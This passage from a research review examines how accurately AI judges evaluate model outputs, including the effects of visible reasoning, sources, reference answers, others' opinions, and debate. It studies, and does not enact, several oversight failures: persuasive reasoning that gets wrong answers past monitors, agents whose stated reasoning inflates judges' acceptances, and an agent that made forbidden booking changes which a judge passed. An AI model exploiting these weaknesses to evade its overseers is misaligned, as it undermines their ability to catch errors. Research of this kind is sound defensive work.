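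Equal weights also didn't give the criteria equal influence, because the judge's scores separated good from bad answers more widely on some criteria than on others. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores and make the separation equal, the share of perfectly ranked groups fell from 75% to 70%. One reason is that scaling up the scores on a criterion where the judge barely separates good from bad answers also scales up their errors.

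Evidence on whether unequal weights help is mixed. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts on them fixed and found no consistent gain from changing the weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) reports improvements of up to 5.79% over equal weights when a language model set the weights by comparing the importance of criteria in pairs. These weights need no checked cases, so they avoid the variance that comes from a small sample. But they depend on the model knowing the subject, and according to the paper it may not in fields such as healthcare.

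*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested weights learned from different numbers of labeled examples. AI judges compared pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and the researchers learned a weight for each attribute from the labels. The table shows how often four judges agreed with the labels on new pairs. Label counts are per data source, and there were 17 sources.

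| Judge | Its own overall verdict | 32 labels | 128 labels | 256 labels | All training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.0% | 66.7% | 67.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 67.2% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 70.0% | 71.9% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 66.7% | 69.0% | 70.2% | 72.0% |

With 32 labels, the learned weights made two of the four judges slightly worse, including the one that started out best, but with 256 labels all four improved. Cao and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself and so can fit the examples much more freely. With 256 labels, fine-tuning did worse than learned weights on all four judges and left two of them worse than they had started. With all the training labels, it did better than learned weights on three of the four. The bias-variance account predicts this pattern.

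The study doesn't show whether equal weights would have done even better with 32 labels, because it compared learned weights with each judge's own overall verdict. Many of the labels record preferences, so agreeing with them isn't always the same as being correct.

Suppose a team has 40 checked pairs of answers and eight cues. That is five pairs per cue, a ratio well within the range where tallying has performed well. If a cue separates 30% of the pairs, the team has only 12 usable cases for it. A cue with a true validity of 0.60 has about a 23% chance of being right in at least 9 of those 12 cases, which would make its validity appear to be 0.75 or more.

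The team should therefore set the direction of each cue from what it knows, start with equal weights and adjust them only slightly using the checked pairs. It can choose how much to adjust them by repeatedly holding out some pairs, learning from the rest and testing on the held-out pairs. If it knows from similar work that one cue is much better than the others, take-the-best is a reasonable starting point instead.

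A human reviewer can't follow a formula as easily. If she doesn't know which cues are best, she can use a rule described by Gigerenzer and Brighton: look at cues in any order until two favor the same answer, then choose that answer. If she tends to overweight a cue, the team can have two comparable groups of reviewers judge the same checked pairs, one with the cue and one without, and hide the cue if the group without it does better.

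## AI judges that see a model's reasoning as well as its answer

Testing whether a cue helps is easier when the judge is an AI model, because the same model can judge the same answer with and without the cue. Tu and colleagues ran this test using the reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote before each answer as the cue. Ten models judged its answers to 500 questions each from Natural Questions (mostly single facts), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), and GSM8K (grade-school math). Six of the ten also judged its answers to 500 competition math problems from MATH500.

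The judges had to reply without first writing out any reasoning of their own. They were to say "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" if they weren't, so a rejection could mean doubt rather than a belief that the answer was wrong.

### Factual questions

Only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions were correct. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, it accepted 57.8% of them if it saw the answer alone and 88.0% if it also saw the reasoning. The share of its judgments that were correct fell from 58.2% to 33.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stricter when it saw the reasoning. It accepted 18.8% of the answers, down from 43.0%, and its share of correct judgments rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

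One example suggests how seeing a model's reasoning can help a judge. Qwen3-8B was asked when Toyota first came to the United States and answered 1958, but the correct answer is 1957. Its reasoning included a remark that some sources might give 1957, but still ended with 1958. Strong judges rejected the answer once they had read the reasoning.

Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning misleads weak judges, while strong judges can partly use it as evidence. But when three quarters of the answers are wrong, a judge can raise its agreement with the truth just by rejecting more answers. The balanced accuracies in this table are calculated from the paper's figures for Natural Questions.

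| Judge | Released | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, with reasoning | Balanced accuracy, answer only | Balanced accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 58.2% | 33.2% | 67% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | April 2025 | 58.0% | 36.4% | 67% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 41.4% | 36.8% | 60% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 38.6% | 28.4% | 56% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | July 2024 | 54.0% | 41.4% | 68% | 60% |
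| GLM-4-32B | April 2025 | 52.0% | 35.8% | 68% | 58% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | April 2025 | 79.4% | 52.8% | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 79% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 63.4% | 76.2% | 73% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 75.8% | 84.0% | 81% | 74% |

Nine of the ten judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, had lower balanced accuracy when they saw the reasoning. Seeing it led Claude to reject 81 more of the 384 wrong answers, but also 40 more of the 116 right ones. An overseer who faces the same mix of answers and minds both kinds of error equally would still be better off showing Claude the reasoning. If half the answers were right, the same rates would make Claude less accurate with the reasoning than without it.

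Balanced accuracy has a weakness too, because it drops toward 50% when a judge accepts or rejects nearly everything. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for separating skill from leniency, provides a check. It assumes that each answer gives the judge some impression of correctness, and that the judge accepts any answer whose impression exceeds a threshold. The measure d′ is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, in standard deviations:

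d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A judge that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones has a d′ of 0.

d′, calculated from the same figures, fell for all ten judges. Qwen3-8B's fell from 1.02 to 0.65 and Claude's from 1.88 to 1.59. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell only from 1.49 to 1.40, but it still fell, so the model's gain in balanced accuracy seems to have come from a better-placed threshold rather than greater skill. With only 116 right answers, the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the overall pattern supports the same-judge claim for these questions.

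A judge's threshold for accepting answers can also move for no obvious reason. When Claude saw only the answers, it accepted 43% of those from Qwen3-8B but 14% of those from the larger Qwen3-14B, even though Qwen3-14B was right more often.

The results for HotpotQA are similar. Balanced accuracy fell by 2 to 11 percentage points for all nine judges other than Claude, whose row appears to contain a misprint. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest drop, from 73% to 62%, because it accepted only 32% of the right answers after reading the reasoning, down from 62%.

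### Mathematics

On GSM8K, all ten judges agreed with the truth more often when they saw the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75% to 95%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 68% to 57% because it accepted almost every answer.

When Qwen3-8B saw only the answers, it rejected 130, of which 18 were wrong. When it also saw the reasoning, it rejected five, of which four were wrong. An overseer who sent every rejected answer to a person would then have far fewer to check, but would miss 26 of the 30 wrong answers instead of 12. With so few wrong answers, balanced accuracy and d′ (which rises when the judge sees the reasoning) are both imprecise measures of the judge's skill.

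Tu and colleagues therefore built a balanced set from MATH500, with 70 right answers and 70 wrong ones. Agreement with the truth and balanced accuracy are the same thing on such a set. Five of the six judges did worse with the reasoning:

| Judge | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.6% | 56.4% |
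| GPT-4o | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6% | 62.1% |

On all 500 problems, where 85% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B's agreement rose slightly when it saw the reasoning. Its ten-point fall on the balanced set mostly reflects greater leniency, since it rejected only 11 answers, all of them wrong. GPT-4o's decline is easier to interpret because it made more errors of both kinds, accepting six wrong answers instead of one and rejecting eight right answers instead of five. Llama-3.1-8B made fewer errors of both kinds, so the reasoning did help it.

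Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found that seeing the worked solution helped other AI judges. They tested three small commercial models from 2025 (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) on 40 MATH500 problems. Seeing the solution raised the models' average accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% when they had to give an immediate verdict, and from 85.0% to 90.8% when they could think briefly first. Nineteen students judged the same problems, and their accuracy fell from 83.6% to 80.9% when they saw the solution.

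The jump from 55.0% exaggerates the benefit because Zhu and colleagues chose problems on which immediate verdicts based on the answers alone would be wrong about half the time. Almost any change to what the judges saw was likely to improve that score. The gain of about six points for judges that could think first is a better estimate of the benefit.

Reasoning may also help judges more in mathematics than on factual questions, because a judge can check whether one line of a calculation follows from the last, while checking a claim about a music video requires something outside the text. Zhu and colleagues tested a related idea by having a model compare each answer's explanation with several alternative answers and rewrite the explanation to flag any disagreements. The rewritten explanations helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones on both math collections, whichever of three models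 had written the original answers. They gave no consistent benefit on factual questions.

Tu and colleagues' judges could not write out such checks. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that features such as an answer's length or position affected a model's verdict less when the model reasoned first. Some of the harm from showing a judge another model's reasoning may therefore come from making the judge give a verdict without reasoning first.

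### Stronger models write more convincing errors

The strong judges did much worse when a stronger model wrote the reasoning. With DeepSeek-V3.1 answering Natural Questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 51.6% once it saw the reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 90.0% to 55.8%. The mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the drop, because nearly half of DeepSeek's answers were right and balanced accuracy also fell, from 88% to 55% for GPT-4o and from 90% to 57% for Claude. GPT-4o rejected 83% of the wrong answers when it saw them alone, but only 13% when it also saw the reasoning.

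In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's full solutions, reasoning before each verdict. Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The paper's explanation is that weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious slips, while strong models were more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then build a consistent solution on it.

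Training can have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues studied an open model, Tulu3.1-8B, after successive stages of training. They looked at wrong GSM8K answers that judges had accepted without seeing an explanation. After the model had learned from example answers, judges who saw its explanations caught 72% of these errors. After the next stage, which trained it to produce responses that evaluators preferred, they caught 60%. The researchers suggest that the more polished explanations showed fewer signs of error.

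Stronger judges still tended to be more accurate, so these findings are not a reason to prefer weaker ones. In Tu and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, the three strongest judges still had the highest balanced accuracies after reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that balanced accuracy generally rose with a judge's own ability to solve the problems, but on hard math problems it leveled off at around 65% even as judges became more capable.

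### Newer judges

All of Tu and colleagues' judges date from 2024 or 2025. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, nine released in 2025 and five in 2026. The judges saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong. The researchers varied only the explanation shown with each answer.

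On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 28.6% when they saw step-by-step reasoning. They also rejected fewer right answers, 11.7% compared with 23.3%. Average d′, which measures how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones, showed no clear change, so in this experiment reasoning mainly made them more lenient. Accuracy fell by less than two points, so it reflected little of the increase in accepted errors.

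The results for three of the 2026 models show how much judges differ. Balanced accuracy is again a calculation from the published rates.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, without → with reasoning | Right answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Balanced accuracy, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% → 63.5% | 90.5% → 86.9% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% → 27.1% | 90.5% → 91.7% | 63% → 59% |
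| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% → 34.4% | 77.4% → 78.6% | 53% → 56% |

GPT-5.4's change amounts to eight more wrong answers accepted out of 96, so these differences are uncertain. Still, newer models don't all respond to reasoning in the same way. The results may differ from those on Natural Questions partly because these judges could check an explanation against the image, while Tu and colleagues' judges had only their memory.

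Judges that could answer a question themselves could still accept a wrong answer to it, like the language models that chose the wrong river despite knowing both lengths. On a separate set of easy questions, the 14 models answered 93% correctly on their own. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions when they saw only the answers, but only 77% when the answers came with a persuasive explanation.

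Asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict didn't stop explanations from raising their ratings of wrong answers either. Cai and colleagues had more success telling judges to be conservative about accepting answers, or to work out their own answer first. Both instructions increased the rejection of wrong answers on average, but not for every judge. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points and lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0. The main tests also kept each judge's built-in reasoning at its lowest setting, so the same models might do better at a higher one.

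People may gain more from seeing a model's reasoning than these averages suggest. In an experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), seeing the reasoning raised people's acceptance of answers to difficult science and math questions from 57.3% to 64.5%, but it also raised their accuracy from 53.8% to 60.4%. Each group had only 25 people.

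AI judges called monitors check AI agents for misbehavior rather than wrong answers. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that monitors often did better with less information and calls this "the less-is-more effect for automated oversight". In other tests, monitors caught more misbehavior when they could read an agent's reasoning. But that reasoning isn't always reliable evidence of what happened, and *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's stated reasoning alone can greatly increase judges' false acceptances.

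### Is fluent reasoning a weak cue with too much weight?

Fluent reasoning may be evidence that an answer is correct, but judges may give it too much weight. Testing this requires knowing both how much weight judges give to fluency and how well fluency predicts correct answers.

Tu and colleagues tested how much weight judges give to reasoning by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The questions came from the Natural Questions dataset, and the model answered 44.8% of them correctly. The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted.

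| Judge | Original reasoning | Irrelevant facts at the start | Irrelevant facts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The researchers added these sentences after Qwen3-8B had answered, so they couldn't have affected whether the answers were right. GPT-4o accepted so few answers with the facts at the start that it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones, and DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected at least 98%. Both judges gave the odd sentences far too much weight, even if a judge that hadn't been told about the experiment might reasonably have treated them as signs of a malfunctioning model.

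Changing one of the four facts to a false statement, such as that a year has 100 days, lowered acceptance a little further for most judges. Adding more false statements had no consistent effect. Breaking the coherence had already caused most of the drop in acceptance, which suggests that the judges had relied on coherence when they accepted the original reasoning.

Fluency may be the wrong name for the cue, however, because the judges were persuaded by a coherent case for the particular answer. Cai and colleagues also gave them fluent explanations that mentioned examining the image carefully but contained no specifics, and these made the judges slightly less likely to accept an answer. Reasoning borrowed from a different question made them much less likely to accept it. But some judges do respond to style alone. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that phrases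 such as "wait, let me think" could influence judges' verdicts.

The validity of the cue is harder to establish. Every answer in Tu and colleagues' experiment came with reasoning, so only differences in the quality of that reasoning could separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that these differences are informative when a weak model wrote the solution, because its errors are often visible, but much less informative when a strong model did.

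Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied the related problem of whether a reader can tell which reasoning steps mattered. They stopped a model's reasoning after each step and had the model continue from there 50 times, counting how often it reached its original final answer. They called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching that answer by more than ten percentage points.

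In one geometry solution, the model suggested in two similar-looking steps that it might have made an error. The first step had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. In the second, the model found a wrong sign in the coordinates of a point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

Only about 2% of the steps in the main test were consequential. Four Qwen models tried to identify them from the text, and the best, Qwen3.6-27B from 2026, scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models that Du and colleagues trained for the task did much better, reaching about half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong but only 10–20% when it was right.

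This is only indirect evidence about the judges' cue, because a step can strongly influence a wrong answer. The main results also came from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, released in 2025. Still, they suggest that a judge impressed by a careful-looking passage may be giving weight to text that did not affect the answer.

A judge can also count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with the AI predictions. When Qwen3-8B named Amanda Kessel as the girl in the video, the judge could already see the model's conclusion in its answer. The reasoning repeated that conclusion at greater length, and a judge that treated it as separate confirmation would become more confident without any new evidence.

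Researchers could directly test how well coherent reasoning predicts a correct answer. Raters would see a right and a wrong answer to the same question, without knowing which is which, and pick the one with more coherent reasoning. Comparing the results across weak and strong models would show whether judges need to trust coherence less as the models they judge improve.

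## AI judges given sources, reference answers and other people's opinions

Besides a model's reasoning, developers can show an AI judge the documents an answer should agree with, a reference answer, the rules the model had to follow, or an earlier reviewer's verdict. The model under review didn't write any of these, so they can't contain its argument for a wrong answer, but some of them still make judges less accurate.

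Kumar and colleagues, at the company Hosho, held the judge fixed and varied what it could read, using seven public collections of tasks and AI outputs. Before each round they wrote down their predictions, with numerical thresholds for success. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met their threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. The record of these predictions is in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check it. Most of the numerical predictions derived from theory failed, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory.

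The effect of extra material depends on how it relates to the right verdict. A judge is missing information if the right verdict depends on a document it hasn't seen. A document is irrelevant if it has no bearing on the verdict, and misleading if a judge that takes it at face value will lean toward the wrong verdict, which can happen even when everything in it is true.

### Missing information

Withholding the source usually reduces accuracy far more than choosing a cheap judge. In one test, three judges had to say whether a source document supported each of 1,100 claims. Without the document, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, not much better than chance. With the document, the worst of them had 0.775. The cheapest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved by 22 percentage points, from 0.575 to 0.795, when it was shown the document. Using Opus instead of Gemini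 without the document improved accuracy by only about one point, at 10 to 17 times the price.

The test favors the informed judges, because a claim can be true even if a particular document doesn't support it. But a company whose assistant is supposed to answer from retrieved passages needs this kind of check.

The earlier example, in which an assistant replied that its passages didn't settle the cost of a second floor, shows why a more capable judge gained so little. The reply was wrong because a passage gave a price per square foot. If the passages had contained nothing about cost, the same reply would have been right, and a judge that reads only the reply can't tell the two cases apart.

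Two situations that look identical to a judge must receive the same verdict, or at least the same chance of each verdict. Suppose the judge accepts the reply with probability p. It is right with probability p when the passages contain no price and with probability 1 − p when they do, so its balanced accuracy over the two cases is

[p + (1 − p)] / 2 = 1/2

whatever p is. No amount of skill changes this.

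Kumar and colleagues turn the limit into a test of whether a judge has seen enough. Let w be the material that an output has to respect, and let h(w) be the part of it that reaches the judge. The judge has seen enough if, whenever h(w) = h(w′), every output deserves the same verdict under w as under w′. The judge doesn't need to see everything to meet this condition; for the house question, the one sentence with the price would be enough.

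Real cases are rarely identical in this strict sense. A judge may remember something about building costs, which gives it some further evidence, though unreliable. The limit also applies only to judges without the source, and a judge that has the source can still fail to use it.

Examining the answer more closely does not replace access to the source. When Kumar and colleagues added a program that looked for contradictions within each answer, the uninformed judge made fewer false complaints, but it found only 30% of the marked errors, down from 65%. The errors contradicted the source but not other parts of the answer.

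Sources did not always help the judge much. When it checked summaries of long documents, seeing the document raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. On translations from English, seeing the original lowered the share of errors the judge found by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian. The researchers suggest that the original drew the judge's attention to meaning and away from other faults.

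### Acting on an uninformed judge's complaints

A judge with missing information can overlook errors, and it can do further harm if a system acts on its complaints. Kumar and colleagues had two small open models answer prompts with requirements that a program could check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. The first answers met 84% of 1,664 requirements. A judge then listed the faults it found, the models revised their answers once, and the program checked them again.

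After models revised their answers using feedback from a judge that had seen the answers but not the prompts, the answers met only 70% of the requirements. They met 87% when the researchers simply told the models to revise, 88% with an informed judge's feedback, and 90% with a perfect list of the failed requirements. With the uninformed judge's feedback, the models met 90 requirements they had previously failed, about as many as the 98 without feedback, but they also broke 331 they had already met, compared with 56 without feedback.

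Many companies might hide part of the prompt from a judge, such as the instructions a developer gives the system before the user arrives, though few would hide all of it. In a follow-up with 300 answers, the judge saw the user's request with the checkable requirements removed. Its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

The result does not fully hold on other tasks. On factual questions, feedback from a judge without the supporting text lowered the share of correct answers from 77% to 73%, and telling the model to revise without feedback lowered it to 74%. On grade-school math, telling the model to revise without feedback did the most harm, lowering accuracy from 88% to 69%. A model can reread a prompt to check whether it kept to a word limit, but it has no new information to check a finished calculation against.

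### A policy document that made the judge stricter

Giving a judge the missing rules doesn't guarantee better judgment either. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied AI agents that served simulated airline and retail customers and could change bookings and orders. In one case, the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, and the judge passed the episode because the conversation had gone smoothly.

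Two people labeled 120 episodes. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change and 55 in which it had done everything correctly. Im then had three models judge the full transcripts, with and without the policy.

| Judge | Forbidden changes caught (of 11), without → with policy | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55), without → with policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
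| GPT-4.1 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 → 11 | 11 → 40 |

The policy hardly affected the two weaker judges. It led the strongest judge to catch every forbidden change, but also to fail most episodes in which the agent had done nothing wrong.

In a wider set of 53 episodes, the agent made the wrong decision about changing the customer's data, for example by changing the wrong thing or failing to make a change. GPT-5.6 Sol marked 34 of these as failures without the policy and 51 with it. When these are compared with the 55 fully correct episodes, the judge's ability to tell good episodes from bad is about the same in both conditions, with a d′ of about 1.2. Balanced accuracy falls from 72% to 62% because the policy made the judge more likely to fail good and bad episodes alike.

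There were only eleven forbidden changes, and the labels are open to dispute. The two labelers were Im and someone from the same organization. They often disagreed about whether an agent had followed the policy, and settled on a rule that forgave any misstep the agent corrected before the episode ended. A judge that read the policy literally may have marked some episodes as failures because of those missteps.

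Im also tried a simple rule that never read the conversation. It compared whether the task called for a change to the data with whether the agent had made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only 2 of the 55 correct episodes. But the rule used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether the task called for a change. Before a company could use the rule, someone would have to work that out for each type of request.

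### Irrelevant information

Irrelevant documents did little harm when the judge also had the true source. Kumar and colleagues tested an AI judge on answers in which people had marked the errors. The judge found 92% of the errors when given only the true source, 90% when two irrelevant documents were added, and 87% when ten were added. Without any source, it found 61%.

In another test, the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim in the answer, which together made up 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole source. Its false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. The result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set.

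The 98% figure needs some care, because the judge still found 87% of the errors when it saw everything except those sentences. Its false complaints nearly tripled, however, so the relevant sentences helped it recognize correct statements more than they helped it find errors.

These tests don't show a less-is-more effect. Cutting the least relevant 89% of the source gave the judge less to read but didn't make it more accurate. By contrast, useless draws weakened people's conclusions in the bead experiment, and irrelevant facts inserted into a model's reasoning made AI judges reject its answers. Those facts were part of what the judges were assessing, whereas the extra documents in these tests were supplied separately.

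(All the shares of errors found in these tests depend on a small language model, which decided whether each complaint matched an error that people had marked. In a related test, a stricter method based on quoted text showed no benefit from the source in the share of errors found. An uninformed judge quotes so much of an answer that it covers most of the errors by accident.)

### Misleading documents and reference answers

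An irrelevant document misleads a judge that mistakes it for the source. Kumar and colleagues replaced the true source with one of the same length that belonged to a different answer from the same kind of task. The judge made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source and 20.9 with the wrong one. These counts are high partly because they combine three runs of the judge. The judge also found more of the real errors with the wrong source than with none (76% compared with 61%), but apparently only because it flagged more of the text.

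A correct document can mislead a judge too. In one test, the judge had to flag sentences in news summaries that misreported the original article. Sometimes it also saw a human-written reference summary.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
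| The reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The judge's precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to a real error, rose from 54% to 74% when it saw the article. Adding the reference summary lowered precision to 58%, removing 82% of the gain. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same balanced accuracy.

The likely reason is that many summaries of an article can be correct. A true sentence may report something that the reference summary leaves out, and the judge seems to treat the omission as a sign of error. An ideal judge with both documents would check the sentence against the article and ignore the omission. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the two short summaries because that was easier than searching the article, but they didn't test this explanation.

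The reference answer helped the judge on questions with a single correct answer. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and answer, 0.852 with a supporting text, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead of the text. Some of these judgments were easy, since a correct answer largely repeats the reference.

When the judge had neither the text nor the reference, it judged answers to the same questions more accurately if the question was hidden too. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790. It flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question, compared with 20% when it saw only the answers. Perhaps the question led it to recall its own answer, often a wrong one, and use that as the reference. The instructions also differed slightly between the two conditions, so the question may not be the only cause.

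### Misleading by omission

A record can mislead by leaving something out. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check answers that cited internet standards. Some answers cited a standard that had already been replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old standard and its replacement, which was often enough to work out that the old one was out of date.

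When also given a correct record of replacements, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 of the outdated standards as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Incomplete record added | Record labeled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it was incomplete |
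|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it, and this also happened when the researchers deleted a different random half. Even a true record had this effect. When it accurately listed the standards as having "no replacement recorded", the judges caught between 0 and 11.

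This is good evidence for the same-judge claim, but whether to withhold a record depends on how incomplete it is. If the catch rates in the test held at every level of completeness, GPT-5.5 would catch fewer outdated citations with the record than without it once more than about 7% of replacements were missing. The threshold would be about 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures leave out false alarms, which the record reduced. Working from the texts alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly said that 8 of 48 valid older standards had been replaced, and with the record it made no such mistakes.

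The warning brought those mistakes back. GPT-5.5 again flagged 8 of the 48, though the record was correct about all of them. So the warned judges seem to have ignored the record instead of weighing it against the texts.

### Other people's opinions

When one judge reviews another's work, it often sees the earlier verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects GPT-4.1 when it classifies business messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited. On 222 messages that an older model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time on its own, but only 11.3% of the time when it saw the older model's label.

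On 219 other messages, the researchers attached a wrong label at random. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and the model switched to the attached label on 17 of the 167 messages it classified correctly without the label. The label came with a note that this was a repeat attempt, so the label may not account for the whole drop. Telling the model to disregard such information prevented the drop, but the instruction didn't help in a separate test where the model scored a summary and saw an earlier low score.

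AI judges that can check the facts for themselves can still be swayed by a false opinion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools to inspect the work of AI agents, for instance by running code or querying a database. They recorded each judge's verdict, then repeated the test with an opinion that contradicted it. The weak version of the opinion came from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work, and the strong version reported a senior expert's confident conclusion. Averaged over judges and data sets, the weak opinion overturned 11% of initially correct verdicts and the strong one 31%.

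In one case, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, but had also read that an expert considered the work a failure. It marked the work as failed, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." A panel of other language models classified 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's as cases like this, in which the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. In most of their harmful reversals, then, these two judges had the evidence they needed.

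Some deference to an expert is reasonable. If a judge is right 76% of the time and an expert 90%, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree about whether the work succeeded, the expert is right about 74% of the time. But the opinions in this experiment always contradicted the judge, so they were right only when the judge had been wrong. The table shows accuracy with no opinions, with opinions contradicting only the correct verdicts, and with opinions contradicting every verdict.

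| Judge | No opinion | Against correct verdicts only | Against every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge on its own and the least accurate when given false opinions against its correct verdicts. This only weakly supports the weaker-judge claim. The four judges' accuracies on their own were within six points of one another, and because each judge received opinions against its own verdicts, they didn't all read the same false statements. Sonnet 4.6 had also produced the work under review in two of the five data sets, which may have made it more likely to keep a favorable verdict.

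Sonnet's accuracy barely changed when the opinions opposed every one of its verdicts, because they corrected about as many mistakes as they caused. A blanket instruction to ignore opinions therefore also prevents some useful corrections. When Brown and colleagues added a line telling Sonnet not to defer to any earlier review, it reversed 5% of its correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong ones, down from 30%.

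## Debate and consultancy with judges who know less than the debaters

An AI judge that reads one confident opinion may defer to it, even after checking the facts for itself. Debate gives the judge two opposing opinions, each with reasons. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one, so that a judge could pick the right side of a question it couldn't answer alone.

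### How the two methods work

Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) in four steps:

1. The experimenters take a question with one right and one wrong answer, and assign each answer to one of two AI debaters.
2. Both debaters write an opening argument at the same time, without seeing the other's.
3. Each reads what the other wrote and replies. There are three rounds in all, with at most 150 words per argument.
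4. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

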